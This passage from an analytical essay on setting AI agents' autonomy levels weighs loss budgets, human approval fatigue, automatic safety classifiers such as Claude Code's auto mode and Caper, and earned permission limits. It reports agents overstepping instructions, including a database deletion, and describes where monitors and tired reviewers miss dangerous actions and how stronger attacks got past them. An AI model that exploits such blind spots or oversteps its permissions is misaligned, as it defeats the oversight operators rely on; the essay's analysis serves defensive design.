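| Editor of versioned files | $200 to restore ten files | $12,000 to restore 600 files | A person approves publishing, and the agent can't erase old versions | Observer for edits, approver for publishing |
| Buyer from known payees | $600 to a dishonest supplier | $1,500 | Software checks each payment against the payee list and caps | Observer under the caps, approver for new payees |
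| Assistant with email and open payments | $5,000 | $50,000 in the account, and the whole mailbox | Nothing checks messages or transfers | Collaborator, with the user sending every message and payment |

All four have the same compromise rate, but the rule allows them very different amounts of freedom. It also shows when review would cost more than it is worth. If the buyer places 120 orders a month, reviewing each one at $8 would cost $960, more than the $600 it should expect to lose.

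A different rate would change some of these answers. The $1,000 budget covers 20 typical compromises a month for the reader and five for the editor, but only one for the buyer. At three compromises a month, the buyer would need review or tighter caps, while the reader and editor could continue unchanged. The assistant's expected loss would fit the budget at one compromise every five months, but the assistant would still fail the rule because a single compromise could cost $50,000 and expose a mailbox full of other people's information.

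The results also depend on how each agent's output is used. The reader passes only if its summaries go to people. If the buyer acts on them, an attacker can use a web page to influence what the buyer orders. The editor passes only if its files are documents. If other software runs them automatically, a planted line of code can do damage before anyone restores the old version.

An operator can choose different levels for different tasks. The assistant could sort mail unsupervised, with its web access switched off, and still need a person to approve anything it sends. It could move up to level 4 if someone reliably checked each message and payment.

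### How well do people check?

Approval is one of the most common safeguards for agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 of the 21 products they examined. But *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if the approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy level is higher than the stated one.

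Anthropic has published the most about this, using data from its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the usual description of *approval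 fatigue*.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic check, which blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers caught only six of the 116, so adding a person to the automatic check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people probably take more care with a real database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. But the gap is so large that real reviewers could be several times better than the testers and still do worse than auto mode.

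People seem to give more attention to decisions that are worth their time. Claude Code can present a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions, where people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

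Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This works for an edit that someone can undo, but not for a transfer that has gone through before anyone interrupts.

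Agents often produce more work than people can watch. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Careful reading may not be enough, because an agent can influence the person meant to check it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practising analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of a coding agent. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

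Neither option was wrong, so the analysts didn't make mistakes by agreeing. But the agent in this study argued honestly for its option. A compromised agent seeking approval for a payment could argue dishonestly, and the person who approves the payment may believe that the decision was their own.

Poor checking also makes fewer reviews worth paying for. The shop's $8 review of a $200 refund was worthwhile above a 4% chance of fraud with a perfect reviewer, but the threshold rises to 29% if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of fraudulent requests. An operator can measure how many wrong requests its own reviewers catch by planting some among the real ones and using software to stop them from taking effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such tests, along with records of how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request.

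### What automatic checks cost and what they miss

Auto mode replaces the human approver with a second model. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because developers can review and reverse the edits. Most other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking and would, on its own, block 8.5% of harmless actions. When the filter flags an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning, which reduces false blocks to 0.4%.

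The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. An instruction planted on a web page therefore can't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns control to a person.

The second look also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might take a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

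A check that reads only the command can also miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes files that the computer can recreate, but in another, where someone has altered the build script, it deletes the source code.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access, then has a model check what changed. If the model flags the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of tasks in which a tool hid the harmful behaviour, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of these tasks. One of the six systems was auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as its classifier. Wu and colleagues built this set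 of tasks themselves, but Caper also did best on an independent set, allowing harm in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for the next-best system.

Automatic checks are also much cheaper. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a person who earns $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each request. Reviewing a thousand requests would cost about $167. At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, the person would catch one dangerous command for about every $1,200 spent. Caper costs about two cents per task. Even at two cents per command, an automatic check that caught 89% of dangerous commands would cost about $22 for each one it stopped. At a false block rate of 0.4%, it would also stop about four harmless commands for each dangerous one, but the agent can usually find another way to continue.

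Fixed rules require even less human effort where they apply. In Uchibeke's payment experiment, more than 99% of the requests at the levels with payee lists passed the policy check without human involvement. This is why the buyer in the table can run unsupervised.

Results from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

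The evidence on attacks is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the models with no safeguards, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The attacks were also aimed at an older model.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment, which measured typical reviewers, not careful ones.

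Wang and colleagues argue that automation can't replace people here because only the user knows what they want, instructions are often vague, and an attacker who can manipulate an agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it. They write that, as of April 2026, no product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode has since moved closer to relying on a model alone, though it keeps some fixed rules and goes back to asking a person after repeated blocks.

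Their argument is convincing about who should set the limits, but much less convincing about who should approve each step. A person can state an intention clearly once, by writing a list of approved payees, and software can then apply it to every payment, whereas a person approving each payment would get tired. So an operator should use people's attention for plans, limits and the few irreversible actions that matter most, and leave routine commands to automatic checks. For the assistant with email and open payments, a check that stopped 89% of compromises would cut the expected loss from $5,000 a month to $550, which fits the budget. The exposure would still be $50,000 and the whole mailbox, so the operator would also need to reduce the assistant's permissions.

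### Limits that rise with evidence

An operator could start a new agent with low limits and raise them as its record improves, much as European rules allow larger payments to skip an identity check when a firm's fraud rate is low. Suppose the operator tolerates an expected loss of $1 per payment, because each review it avoids saves $8. Then

highest allowed compromise rate = $1 ÷ payment limit

and by the rule of three,

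clean payments needed = 3 × payment limit ÷ $1

| Payment limit | Highest allowed compromise rate | Clean payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 300 |
| $500 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $5,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

An agent that makes 1,000 payments a month could qualify for the $100 limit in nine days and the $500 limit in six weeks, but the $5,000 limit would take 15 months. One compromise during that time would raise the requirement for the $5,000 limit from 15,000 payments to about 24,000. If the operator noticed only half of compromises, the agent would need twice as many clean payments for every limit. With the European tolerance of about five cents, it would need 20 times as many.

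Few agents will stay the same for 15 months. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate covers a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer has to renew it if any of them changes. Earned limits should lapse after such changes too. In Anthropic's September tests, an agent became much easier to hijack when a safeguard handed requests to an older model.

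Testing with planted attacks provides evidence faster than observing ordinary payments. If at most one payment in 100 involves an attack, the agent meets the 0.02% threshold as long as fewer than 2% of attacks succeed. By the rule of three, 150 planted attacks without a success would support that, whereas testing the threshold directly would take 15,000 ordinary payments without a compromise. This method relies on a guess about how common attacks are, and on test attacks that resemble real ones.

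An agent's limits should be raised because its actions turn out well, not because users approve its requests. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns how much supervision its user wants. When a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the agent began to check in less often and skipped approval for low-risk plans, although signs of serious risk still stopped it. This is convenient, but Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so an agent judged by approvals would gain autonomy even if its reviewer were approving requests out of fatigue.

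An operator can also test a new approval rule before using it. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method that saves an agent's completed runs and replays them under different rules for which results to send to a person. Two agents with similar success rates can need very different amounts of review, because some agents' failures are easier to identify in advance.

### Losses that come to seem normal

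Critics of loss budgets can reasonably worry that once a loss is tolerated, a slightly larger one will soon seem tolerable too. Agents' permissions already tend to widen in this way. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Wang and colleagues found that clicks on "always allow" widen an agent's permissions, and that no product had a principled way to narrow them again. They trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to permissions that were too broad for the task.

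A good record can lead operators to give an agent too much autonomy. Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's regulator warned of *automation bias*, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked well before. An operator whose agent has gone a year without a compromise will be tempted to raise the cap on its autonomy, even if nobody attacked the agent that year.

Some of this drift is easy to prevent. Permissions can expire after a month unless someone renews them, and software can ignore rules that are too broad, as auto mode does with blanket permission to run code. When a better model halves losses, an operator can also shrink the budget, unless it chooses to give the agent more freedom instead. Tolerance doesn't have to keep growing. Retailers, for example, restricted self-checkout after they measured what it cost them.

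A harder problem is that the operator sets its own budget and can always raise it. European payment firms can't, because the law fixes their thresholds. For agents, an insurer that prices the limits could play a similar role, or the operator could give the decision to someone who gains nothing from more automation. Without such an outside constraint, the objection is strong.

### When a clean record meets a new attack

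Another objection, supported by good evidence, is that past performance is a poor guide to attacks nobody has tried yet. Attack success against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, and an operator could not have predicted that from its records. In a milder case, Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, but it also began to miss about 2% of the attacks it had caught before.

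This is why the rule has a second condition. A clean record can justify a larger everyday budget, but it should never raise a limit beyond what the operator could survive if every attack succeeded until someone noticed. The agent that earned a $5,000 limit makes about 100 payments in three days, so its exposure without a daily cap is $500,000. An operator that can survive losing only $20,000 over those three days would need a daily cap of about $6,700.

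### Uses to refuse at any rate

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rules out the highest level altogether. Feng and colleagues nearly agree, since they think the risks at level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in a closed environment that can't affect the outside world, and for tasks so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

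A ban on level 5 autonomy would block an agent that only reads public pages and can do little harm, but it would allow an assistant with a bank login and an owner who approves every request. Operators would do better to refuse particular combinations of permissions, whatever the measured rate of compromise.

An agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta should not run unsupervised if the private data belongs to other people. No agent should be able to change its own caps, permissions or logs, since every calculation of exposure depends on those limits holding. An independent safety system has to be able to stop any wrong action that could injure someone, because compensation is no substitute for preventing the injury.

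Existing products block some actions in this way. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Claude Code also has a mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, and even in this mode the agent can't use a tool that the operator has explicitly forbidden.

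Refusing a combination doesn't always mean giving up the task. A clinic could still have an agent that answers patients' questions about opening hours and drafts replies about their treatment, which a nurse then sends. The agent would save less time this way, since the nurse would have to read the drafts properly. If the clinic can't spare a nurse for that, it should limit the agent to questions about opening hours.
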